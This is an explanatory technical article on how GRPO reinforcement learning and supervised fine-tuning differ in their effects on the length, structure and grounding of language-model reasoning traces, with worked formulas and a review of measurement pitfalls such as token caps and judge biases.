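# How reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards changes the length and structure of language-model reasoning, compared with supervised fine-tuning

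## The two ways of training and the question between them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two ways to teach a language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In RLVR, the model attempts each question itself, and a program checks the final answer to determine the reward. Most RLVR work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same question. Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning produces shorter reasoning that stays closer to the evidence than SFT does, even when both methods use the same data.

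A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit, or a punctuation mark. To write, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which developers first set by training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on smaller, more selective material. The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run from a few dozen tokens to tens of thousands.

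### Learning from written solutions

An SFT dataset pairs questions with example answers. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, treat each example answer as a reasoning trace followed by a final answer. For one example, training minimizes this loss:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t of the example answer, and P is the model's current probability for that token given the question and the preceding tokens of the answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.30. Each update adjusts the parameters to lower the total loss, which is the same as raising the log-probability of the example answer.

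The formula contains no term for correctness. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) note in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the objective concerns the likelihood of reference outputs, not success at the task. Training on correct examples may well make the model more accurate, but the loss rewards resemblance to the whole example, including its habits and length. If the arithmetic in an example is checked twice, the model learns to check twice. An example that runs to 900 tokens before the end marker trains the model to continue at 900 positions and to stop at one.

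Measurements in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) fit this account. Traces averaged 7,148 tokens before fine-tuning and 8,361 after SFT, and the paper's explanation is that the model probably picked up the wordiness of its examples. Concise examples should likewise shorten traces. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that human-written solutions may be concise, or differ in style from what the model would write, and warns that training on them can produce superficial imitation. The length of SFT traces therefore depends on the examples, and a comparison that finds long SFT traces may mainly reflect the style of the person or model that wrote them.

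### Learning from checked attempts

RLVR does without the example answer and needs only a way to check the result. The checking program is a verifier, which Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, defines as a program that compares a final answer with the known correct one and assigns a score. For code, a compiler or a set of test cases can do the job, as Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, explains. The score is often simply 1 or 0. One complete answer that the model samples during training is a rollout. A GRPO update then goes as follows:

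1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, say eight. Because it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answers differ.
2. The verifier checks each final answer and returns a reward.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into a group-relative advantage, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. The update pushes up the probability of answers with a positive advantage and pushes down the probability of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

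The slightly altered model then writes fresh answers to the next questions. In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for all the rewards in the group. Suppose two answers of the eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Had seven of the eight been correct, each correct answer would have received only +0.38, and the single wrong one −2.65. A success counts for more on a question that the model usually fails.

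If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Chaudhry sampled eight answers from a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on each of 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, and found that 73 problems had between one and seven correct answers. The other 27 would have given GRPO no signal at the outset. Training on the 73 alone produced nearly the same test accuracy as training on all 100 (77.8 against 78.8 percent), about what one would expect if the uninformative questions add nothing to GRPO training.

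The full objective also has two restraints. A clipping rule limits how much a batch of answers can push a token's probability further once it has moved, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. When the penalty is used, it can pull the model back toward the reference even if every answer in a group gets the same reward. The original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its token count, which affects answer length.

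GRPO is an on-policy method. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) calls GRPO on-policy because its training text comes from the current model or a very recent version of it. SFT usually uses text from another source, very often teacher traces, which are reasoning traces written by another, usually stronger model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning falls between the two because the model samples its own answers, a checker marks them, and the model is then trained on the correct ones with SFT.

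*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts these methods into a single framework. Each method takes the direction in parameter space that would make an answer more probable and multiplies it by a weight. Apart from the penalty and the length division, the methods differ in where the answers come from and what the weight is.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
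|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher traces | Another model, before training | 1 | 1, if the dataset contains any |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model itself, usually before training | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO, with two of eight correct | The model itself, throughout training | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In the usual form of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. A muddled trace that ends in a lucky guess is reinforced as much as a sound derivation, and a well-supported step is penalized if the answer later goes wrong. Shao and colleagues also tried a variant in which a second model scores each step, but most RLVR work scores only the final answer.

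GRPO was designed to save computing resources. Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard algorithm at the time, trains a second network of about the same size as the language model to predict the reward. Shao and colleagues replaced that prediction with the average reward of the group. They sampled 64 answers per question and took the rewards from a learned model, so the first use of GRPO was not RLVR in the strict sense. The algorithm became famous a year later, when DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had developed it, published the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by GRPO with no SFT stage before it. The company sampled 16 answers per question, checked mathematical answers and code by rule, and added a reward for putting the trace between the right tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics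 competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, while the model's answers grew longer.

### Shorter, and better grounded

The opinion under examination makes two claims. The first is that traces contain fewer tokens after GRPO than after SFT. The second concerns grounding, the degree to which the supplied evidence or established fact supports the statements in a trace. Length does not determine grounding, since a 40-token trace can include a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the medical report and a 4,000-token trace can cite the report at every step. A model may even write shorter traces because it has stopped looking things up.

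Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, come close to making both claims at once. They trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and concluded that imitating an expert model produces "prolonged, hesitant, less informative steps, and incorrect reasoning", whereas their GRPO models wrote more concise and effective traces. But they used different data for the two methods. The main SFT set had 126,413 examples and the reinforcement-learning set had 25,195, with no overlap. Questions on which the teacher model's answer showed moments of self-reflection went to reinforcement learning, as the harder cases. The teacher was also a text-only model that worked from captions and other text instead of the images, so an SFT model that describes images badly may have learned to do so from the teacher.

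*Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) provides evidence for the grounding claim but none on length. Radiologists read pairs of traces in random order and chose the more accurate one, judging consistency with the radiology report and with the true list of diseases. The paper presents their choices as further evidence that GRPO improves reasoning. But the radiologists compared a model after SFT with a model after SFT plus GRPO, which tests what a second stage of training adds and doesn't show what GRPO would have done in place of SFT.

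In their plain form, neither training objective measures length or grounding directly. SFT passes on the length of its examples and their care with evidence. RLVR with a reward for correct answers can affect these properties only indirectly, through the kinds of trace that tend to end in a correct answer and through details of the formula. It could plausibly shorten traces, if rambling leads to mistakes, or lengthen them, if extra checking catches mistakes.

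### What "the same data" can mean

The loosest meaning is that both methods use the same questions. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a study of reasoning toward the best explanation, describes a "matched comparison" of this sort, in which SFT and reinforcement learning used the same pool of tasks and the same answer format. The closest reinforcement-learning variant beat SFT on every held-out task with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. But many of the original examples had no complete traces, so the researchers generated synthetic ones for SFT. Only SFT trained on these traces, so if they were poor, they would have made SFT look poor too.

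A stricter comparison would use the same written answers for both methods. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025), a paper on visual reasoning, comes closest. It used outputs from its own GRPO-based training as SFT examples, keeping only those with a reward of at least 0.7. The SFT model still scored lower than the reinforcement-learning model on two reasoning-heavy benchmarks (38.3 against 44.0 percent, and 64.5 against 69.5 percent) and about the same on a counting benchmark. But the reinforcement-learning model had also learned from the outputs below 0.7, which were left out of the SFT data.

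No refinement of that design can make the match exact, because the model writes GRPO's training text during training, and each update changes what it writes next. Someone could save every rollout and use SFT to train a fresh copy of the model on them, but the wrong answers would then carry a weight of 1 and become more probable, whereas GRPO made them less probable. Removing the wrong answers would change the data. Giving them their negative weights and replaying every rollout in the original order from the original starting point would repeat the GRPO run.

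A third possibility is to equalize the number of sampled answers. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons on the same questions usually give SFT one correct answer per question, while GRPO samples eight. With one answer per question, about 15,600 in all, the paper's SFT models performed about as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics but worse on other reasoning tasks. With about 39,000 answers, the number of correct rollouts in the GRPO run, most of that gap closed. With about 138,000, the total number of rollouts, SFT matched reinforcement learning, although some 98,000 of the added answers were wrong. These results concern accuracy, and the SFT text still came from other models. Even so, a difference that many had attributed to the training method was due in large part to the quantity of text, and differences in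 length or grounding could have the same cause.

Sampling the same number of answers does not equalize training either. Chaudhry gave GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning 19,200 rollouts each on the same 100 questions. On the easy questions, rejection-sampling fine-tuning trained on 47.2 million tokens and GRPO on 12.4 million, because the former went over its correct answers several times. On the mixed questions, rejection-sampling fine-tuning trained on fewer tokens than GRPO, 15.9 million against 23.0 million. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that passed the filter on the mixed questions came from hard ones. If hard questions need longer solutions, the filter makes the examples shorter on average before SFT begins.

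## How length, structure and grounding are measured, and what distorts the measures

### Length

Researchers usually measure the length of a reasoning trace in tokens. Different models' tokenizers split the same sentence differently, so to compare two models fairly, researchers should use one tokenizer for both sets of traces or count words. Both models should also answer the same questions, since harder questions tend to draw longer traces.

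A few very long traces can raise the mean length far above the typical length. If nine traces have 1,000 tokens each and a tenth repeats itself for 20,000, the mean is 2,900 and the median is 1,000. A training method that only stopped the repetition would cut the mean by about two thirds and leave the median unchanged. The mean is therefore more useful for estimating compute use, and the median for describing a typical trace.

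Accuracy also affects the mean, through an identity:

mean length = p × (length when correct) + (1 − p) × (length when wrong)

Here p is the share of answers that are correct, and the two lengths are means. Suppose a model averages 2,000 tokens when it is right and 8,000 when it is wrong. At 40 percent accuracy, its mean length is 0.4 × 2,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 5,600 tokens. If training raises accuracy to 70 percent without changing either length, the mean falls to 0.7 × 2,000 + 0.3 × 8,000 = 3,800 tokens. The mean has dropped by 32 percent, although the model has not become more concise.

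*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* contains enough figures to apply the identity to real models. It tested a base model, a GRPO version and an SFT version on the same 80 problems, with 100 attempts at each. In the table below, figures marked "about" are calculated from the identity and the paper's other numbers. The last column gives the mean each trained model would have had if only its accuracy had changed.

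| Model | Accuracy | Tokens when correct | Tokens when wrong | Overall mean | Mean expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.4% | 3,594 | 9,406 | 7,148 | |
| After GRPO | 54.1% | 5,399 | about 9,200 | 7,136 | about 6,260 |
| After SFT | 58.4% | about 5,400 | 12,477 | 8,361 | about 6,010 |

Correct traces grew by half under GRPO, but overall mean length barely changed because the rise in accuracy offset the growth. Correct traces from the SFT and GRPO models are about the same length, so the gap in length between the two methods comes mostly from wrong answers.

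Even the split by correctness can mislead, because training changes which questions a model gets right. If an easy question takes 1,000 tokens to solve and a hard one takes 5,000, a model that solves only the easy one has a mean correct length of 1,000 tokens. Once it solves both, the mean rises to 3,000, even though its solution to the easy question is the same length as before. The paper suggests that GRPO encouraged its model to use more computation on problems it can solve, but newly solved hard problems could account for some of the increase. Comparing lengths question by question, on questions that both models solve, would help separate the two explanations.

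### Token caps

Nearly every experiment sets a token cap and truncates answers that reach it. Five traces that would run to 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens without a cap have a mean length of 6,000. Under a cap of 4,000, the recorded mean is 2,800, or 2,000 if the researchers discard the truncated traces. A second model with the same three shorter traces, but whose two longest would have stopped at 5,000 tokens, would have the same recorded lengths. A mean under a cap is therefore a lower bound on the uncapped mean, and it is hard to interpret without the share of traces that hit the cap. The median is safer, as long as fewer than half the traces hit the cap and the truncated ones are included.

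Truncation also distorts the split between correct and wrong traces. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) scores truncated outputs as wrong and keeps them in the total. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it puts long traces that were cut off in the "wrong" group even if they would have reached the correct answer.

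During GRPO training, the same scoring rule acts as a penalty on length. Suppose that without a token cap, four of eight answers are correct, two after 1,000 tokens and two after 3,500, and the four wrong answers are short. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With a cap of 3,072 tokens, the two long solutions are cut off before their final answer and get zero reward. The two short solutions now have an advantage of +1.73, and the other six answers have −0.58. The update therefore makes the long solutions less probable, even though the reward has no explicit length penalty.

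*PAEC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, used the same cap and found that it truncated about a tenth of answers at the start of training. It warns of "an implicit selection pressure" against very long answers. That pressure was probably much stronger in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where reasoning models get the word "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 traces with sentences that open with "Wait," and then trained it with GRPO. At the start, 48.4 percent of its answers hit a 3,072-token cap. Over 400 steps the average answer shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767, accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent, and "wait" disappeared. The word also disappeared in a control run with a cap of 8,192 tokens, so the tight cap cannot explain its disappearance. The cap is still an obvious possible cause of some of the shortening, as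 is the rise in accuracy.

*DLER* (2025) deliberately uses truncation, which it treats as the simplest form of length penalty. Under GRPO, answers became shorter but accuracy kept falling, which the paper attributes to more variable rewards and biased advantages. When the researchers normalized advantages across the whole batch of questions instead of within each group, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps.

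Researchers who don't want the penalty commonly either leave truncated answers out of the loss or set a generous token cap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the first technique to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) used a cap of 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10 percent of rollouts would exceed it at the start of training.

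SFT involves no such pressure unless someone limits the length of the examples. In the quantum field theory experiment, GRPO ran under a cap of 20,000 tokens, while the teacher models could write up to 32,768. These different limits may explain some of the difference in the length of wrong answers.

### Structure

The simplest way to measure structure is to count phrases that mark backtracking or checking. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) looks for terms such as "wait", "recheck" and "think again". In the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, "wait" made up about 97.2 percent of the matches, so the measure was in effect a count of one word. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* uses a stricter set of 13 patterns, which includes "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake" but leaves out "Hmm" and "Actually". It reports a manual check of these patterns on more than 400 traces. *CEDAR-GRPO*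 identifies backtracking by meaning. It counts admissions of error and changes of approach, but not comparisons of two valid paths or uses of "however" that concede no mistake.

Longer traces have more room for such phrases, so counts per trace and counts per token can give different results. In the quantum field theory study, correct traces averaged 12.9 backtracking events before GRPO and 20.6 after, a rise of 60 percent. Dividing by the mean lengths gives 3.6 events per 1,000 tokens before and 3.8 after, so most of the increase came from longer traces. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) accounts for length by comparing traces at equal relative progress, for instance in their final stretch. Wrong traces still contained more backtracking than correct ones in that comparison.

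A phrase count misses corrections the model makes in other words and includes phrases that correct nothing. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the answer's probability jumps. The word tends to introduce real reconsideration before the jump and a recheck of something already settled after it. When Aneesh and colleagues told a chemistry model to consider alternatives, its backtracking phrases rose from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy did not improve.

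Training can also change what a phrase indicates. Kou and colleagues gave models partly written solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. In one model, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1 to 73.7 percent after an error and from 19.9 to 25.4 percent after correct steps. The model had become better at detecting errors but also more likely to write "wait" when there was no error, and a plain count of the word does not distinguish these two changes. Counts from different sampling settings are also not comparable. The same trained model wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, a setting at which models pick less probable tokens less often.

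Kou and colleagues found that language models can badly mislabel revisions when asked to identify them by meaning. They had experts label 60 sentences from before and after reinforcement learning, and gave the same sentences to two language-model judges. By the experts' labels, the weighted share of revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent. One judge's labels showed a similar rise, from 1.5 to 12.9 percent. The other's showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 percent, because it labelled far too much of the text from before reinforcement learning as revision. The sample is small, but a study that relied on the second judge would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

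More elaborate methods split a trace into steps and record how the steps relate. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns each trace into a graph with eight kinds of step, such as planning, reasoning and reflection, and 14 kinds of link, such as "infer", "verify" and "backtrack". Human annotators agreed closely on both (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89 for steps and 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect agreement). Automatic labelling was less reliable, especially for links, where it scored 0.65 out of 1 against the human labels.

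The graphs show, as phrase counts cannot, that reasoning models checked a recent step 19.1 times per trace on average and a finished answer 6.1 times. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6 percent had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. A measure that treats every sentence alike will therefore penalize a model for mistakes that its final answer did not depend on. Other researchers cluster whole traces by the path they take.

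### Grounding

When a task supplies a text, the simplest test of grounding is a citation check. The model cites the line each statement relies on, and a program checks that the line exists. A stricter program also checks that any quoted words appear in that line, but neither program can determine whether the line supports the statement.

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To measure grounding, researchers can pair the supplied evidence with each statement in the reasoning trace and report the share of statements classified as implied. The result depends on how they divide the trace into statements and whether they include steps that the language model later rejected.

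A grounding score also depends on which texts the measure compares. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) tests whether a trace entails a reference explanation, so a sound solution by another route could score poorly. The paper also uses a larger language model as a judge to rate each trace. For models trained by DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the entailment score was 0.313 at the smallest model size and 0.314 at the largest, while the judge's score rose from 0.134 to 0.576. The paper concludes that the two measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. But accuracy rose from 31.5 to 74.0 percent over the same range, and the judge rated correctness as well as coherence, so its score may have risen largely because more answers were right.

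A language-model judge is the most flexible instrument, but it is less reliable on long traces. The quantum field theory researchers asked a strong model to find the errors in whole traces. On traces above 10,000 tokens, it often picked out lines of reasoning that the original model had already abandoned. The researchers then had a model delete repetition, abandoned attempts and filler without rewriting anything, which left 5 to 15 steps to examine. This made the errors easier to classify, but a score for the shortened text doesn't measure the grounding of the deleted text.

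A judge's scores for different qualities may not provide separate information. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge's ratings of different qualities of a trace all correlated at 0.9 or above, so the researchers used only the overall score. Judges also differ in strictness. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 the harshest of its judges, particularly on fluency, and Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient. In the same paper, correlations between judge scores and a human annotator's ranged from 0.69 for completeness to 0.89 for relevance.

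### Do judges prefer long or fluent text?

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that GPT-4, an early judge, preferred longer answers of comparable quality, which led researchers to adopt win rates with a statistical correction for length. Recent results seem to conflict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on ordinary chatbot answers and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long, so that the right verdict was a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Three judges favoured the padding: Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44). GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet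 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer (−0.12).

All five of those judges were also among Norman and colleagues' 21, so the difference must come from the tests. When two answers have the same content, the judge has no difference in quality to go on, so only the padding can sway it. Soumik's test is probably the better guide for two well-trained models whose traces are about equally good. Formatting also mattered more than length in that test. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content.

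A correlation between length and score does not prove bias, since longer answers may simply be better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models grade exam answers and found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, but a comparison across writers showed no advantage for length. The most important part of the graders' rubric was the official answer. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed reliability, while removing both lowered it from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores.

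Fluency seems to mislead judges more when they see the reasoning trace. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges to mark factual answers with and without the trace. On one set, 23.2 percent of the answers were correct. A small judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8 percent of all the answers without the trace and 88.0 percent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers when it saw the trace, falling from 43.0 to 18.8 percent, apparently because it found errors in the reasoning. Yet even strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the traces came from a more capable model. Inserting true but irrelevant statements into a trace made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer.

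A judge's verdict is more credible if it holds when the preferred model's response is the shorter one, and if people agree with it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both checks for a trained model whose final responses were about twice as long as those of the method it was compared with. The model's win rate was much the same when recalculated using only the pairs in which its response was shorter. People preferred its responses in 85.3 percent of comparisons, and the judge preferred them in 91.3 percent.

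### One question under every measure

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. The model receives this passage:

> Line 1: The Arden bridge opened in 1931.
> Line 2: In 1978 engineers found cracks in a pier and closed the bridge to lorries.
> Line 3: The council rebuilt the pier in 1984, and lorries returned the following year.

The question is how many years the bridge was closed to lorries, and the correct answer is 7. The short trace reads:

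> Salt had corroded the deck, so the bridge closed to lorries in 1978 (line 2). They returned in 1985 (line 3). The closure lasted 7 years.

The long trace reads:

> The bridge closed to lorries in 1978 (line 2). The council rebuilt the pier in 1984 (line 3). So the closure lasted 6 years. That is wrong, because lorries returned a year after the rebuilding (line 3). They returned in 1985. The closure lasted 7 years. Wait, was it 1978? Yes, the bridge closed to lorries in 1978 (line 2). Wait, was it 1985? Yes, lorries returned the year after 1984 (line 3).

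The word counts below leave out the line references, and the statement counts leave out the two questions in the long trace. The judges' scores are invented to show how two plausible judges might differ.

| Measure | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 22 | 63 |
| Result under a 30-word cap | Correct | Truncated, scored wrong |
| Uses of "wait" | 0 | 2 |
| Backtracking by meaning | 0 | 1 |
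| Sentences that lead to the first "7 years", including it | 3 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| Statements that cite an existing line | 2 of 3 (67%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Statements that the passage supports | 2 of 3 (67%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Judge without the passage, out of 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge with the passage, out of 5 | 3 | 4 |

The short trace scores better on length and directness, and slightly better on citations. But its claim about salt appears nowhere in the passage, and it passes the citation check only because the line it cites, line 2, exists. The entailment score penalizes this unsupported claim, so the long trace scores higher on that measure. The long trace makes one unsupported statement, the figure of 6 years, which it later corrects.

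Both uses of "wait" introduce checks that change nothing, and a search for that keyword misses the real correction, which begins "That is wrong." The entailment score also depends on how sentences are divided into claims. Splitting the first sentence of the short trace into a claim about salt and a claim about 1978 would raise its score from 67 to 75 percent. None of the measures can be used to tell whether the model would have answered 7 without writing a trace. That requires an experiment that removes or alters the trace.

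## What the training objectives predict about length

The SFT formula predicts traces about as long as the examples, because the loss is lowest when the model's probability of stopping at each point equals the share of examples that stop there. If a dataset contains two solutions to the same question, one of 200 tokens and one of 2,000, a model that fits the data perfectly writes each half the time, for an average of 1,100 tokens. The prediction is less reliable for questions unlike those in the dataset, because the model has less to copy.

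This calculation assumes that the training software sums the loss over all tokens. If it averages the loss within each example instead, a token of the short solution counts ten times as much as a token of the long one. The fitted model then writes the short solution ten times out of eleven, and the average length falls to about 360 tokens. The original GRPO formula also divides by length, for both wrong and correct answers.

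### Credit and blame per token

Leaving aside clipping and the penalty on drift, a GRPO update moves the parameters in this direction:

(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / Tᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log P(token t of answer i)

G is the number of answers in the group, Aᵢ is the group-relative advantage of answer i, and Tᵢ is its length in tokens. ∇ log P is the change in parameters that makes a token more probable. Each token in answer i has a weight of Aᵢ/Tᵢ, multiplied by a factor of 1/G that is the same for every answer.

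In a group with two correct answers out of eight, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If a wrong answer has 200 tokens, each token gets −0.58/200 = −0.0029. If it has 2,000 tokens, each gets −0.00029, a tenth as much. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, which gives +0.0087 and +0.00087 per token at the same two lengths, so each token in the shorter answer gets ten times as much credit.

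Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this reasoning accounts only for the divisor. A longer answer also has more tokens to add up, so the total weight is −0.58 in both cases. But equal totals don't make the update neutral about length. The token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, so the formula in effect multiplies the gradient of that sum by A/T. If the advantages are treated as fixed scores, following this gradient raises the expected value of A/T, whereas without the division it would raise the expected value of A. For a wrong answer, A/T is −0.0029 at 200 tokens and −0.00029 at 2,000. A model can therefore raise its average A/T without solving any more questions, by making its wrong answers longer or its correct ones shorter.

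### The corrected objective

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this length bias by deriving the gradient of the expected reward, the quantity that training is supposed to maximize. Neither division by length nor division by the standard deviation appears in that gradient. Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the token being drawn cancels out on average. The group mean does include the answer's own reward, but this only rescales the gradient.

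Dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one answer in eight is correct and 0.5 when four are, so dividing by it increases the harder question's weight relative to the easier one by a factor of about 1.5. The corrected objective, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage and divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this correction makes the gradients noisier.

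Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source implementations they examined of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplified. The implementations divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

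To test the correction, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Traces grew under both objectives. Under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five test sets, wrong answers were substantially shorter after Dr. GRPO than after GRPO, and accuracy was maintained. A similar comparison on a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining also showed less growth under Dr. GRPO. These results fit the prediction about wrong answers, but Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from removing the division by length.

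The paper also shows that some apparent gains from reinforcement learning depend on the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds a question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent on the five test sets with no template, 26.5 percent with the template made for Qwen's mathematics models and 0.0 percent with DeepSeek-R1's. The 1.5B version scored 33.1, 24.2 and 7.9 percent. Given a suitable set of questions, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40 percent with all three templates. It therefore seems to gain 32 points with DeepSeek-R1's template but only 7 without a template. The length experiment also used DeepSeek-R1's template, so some of the early growth in both runs may have been the model recovering from an unfamiliar prompt.

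Self-reflection was also present before reinforcement learning. The researchers gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and counted an answer as self-reflective only if a keyword search and a language-model judge agreed. Nearly all the models gave some self-reflective answers, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave them more often, but they were no more accurate than its other answers on nearly half of the questions examined. Longer traces with more checking are therefore weak evidence that training created a new skill.

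### The PPO argument

Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar prediction about length for PPO, by another route. PPO's second network predicts the reward at every token, and the errors in those predictions determine each token's advantage. Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The only reward, r, comes at the last token.
- The predicted reward changes by at most ε from one token to the next.
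- The error at the last token, R, has the same sign as r.
- The software averages the loss over the answer's T tokens, and T is large.

A setting called λ controls how much of the final error reaches earlier tokens. A token k places before the end receives λᵏ × R, so over a long answer the contributions add up to R/(1 − λ). Averaging over T tokens gives

average loss ∝ −R / (T(1 − λ)), plus an error of at most about ε / (1 − λ)

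With the usual λ of 0.95 and R = −0.5, the main term is 10/T, which is 0.01 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so the longer wrong answer has the lower loss. With R = +0.5, the term becomes −10/T, and the shorter correct answer has the lower loss.

In PPO, the credit for correct answers need not equal the penalty for wrong ones. When most answers in a batch are correct, the terms that favour brevity outweigh those that favour length, and the reverse is true when most are wrong. Training on hard questions should therefore lengthen traces, while training on manageable ones should shorten them.

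The argument is weaker than the theorem suggests. The T in the denominator comes only from averaging the loss over the answer, the same step that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in PPO code but not in PPO's formula. If the code sums the losses instead, the main term is −R/(1 − λ), which doesn't depend on length. The error bound is also large. At λ = 0.95 it is 20ε, which exceeds the main term for a 1,000-token answer once the predicted reward shifts by more than 0.0005 per token. The errors may largely cancel in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

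The experiments give the prediction some support. Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems it never solved, so the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout. The traces grew longer as the loss fell. The researchers then proposed training in two phases, first on hard problems to build ability, then on problems the model sometimes solves to make it concise. For the second phase, they used PPO on eight competition problems for fewer than 60 steps.

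| Test set | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
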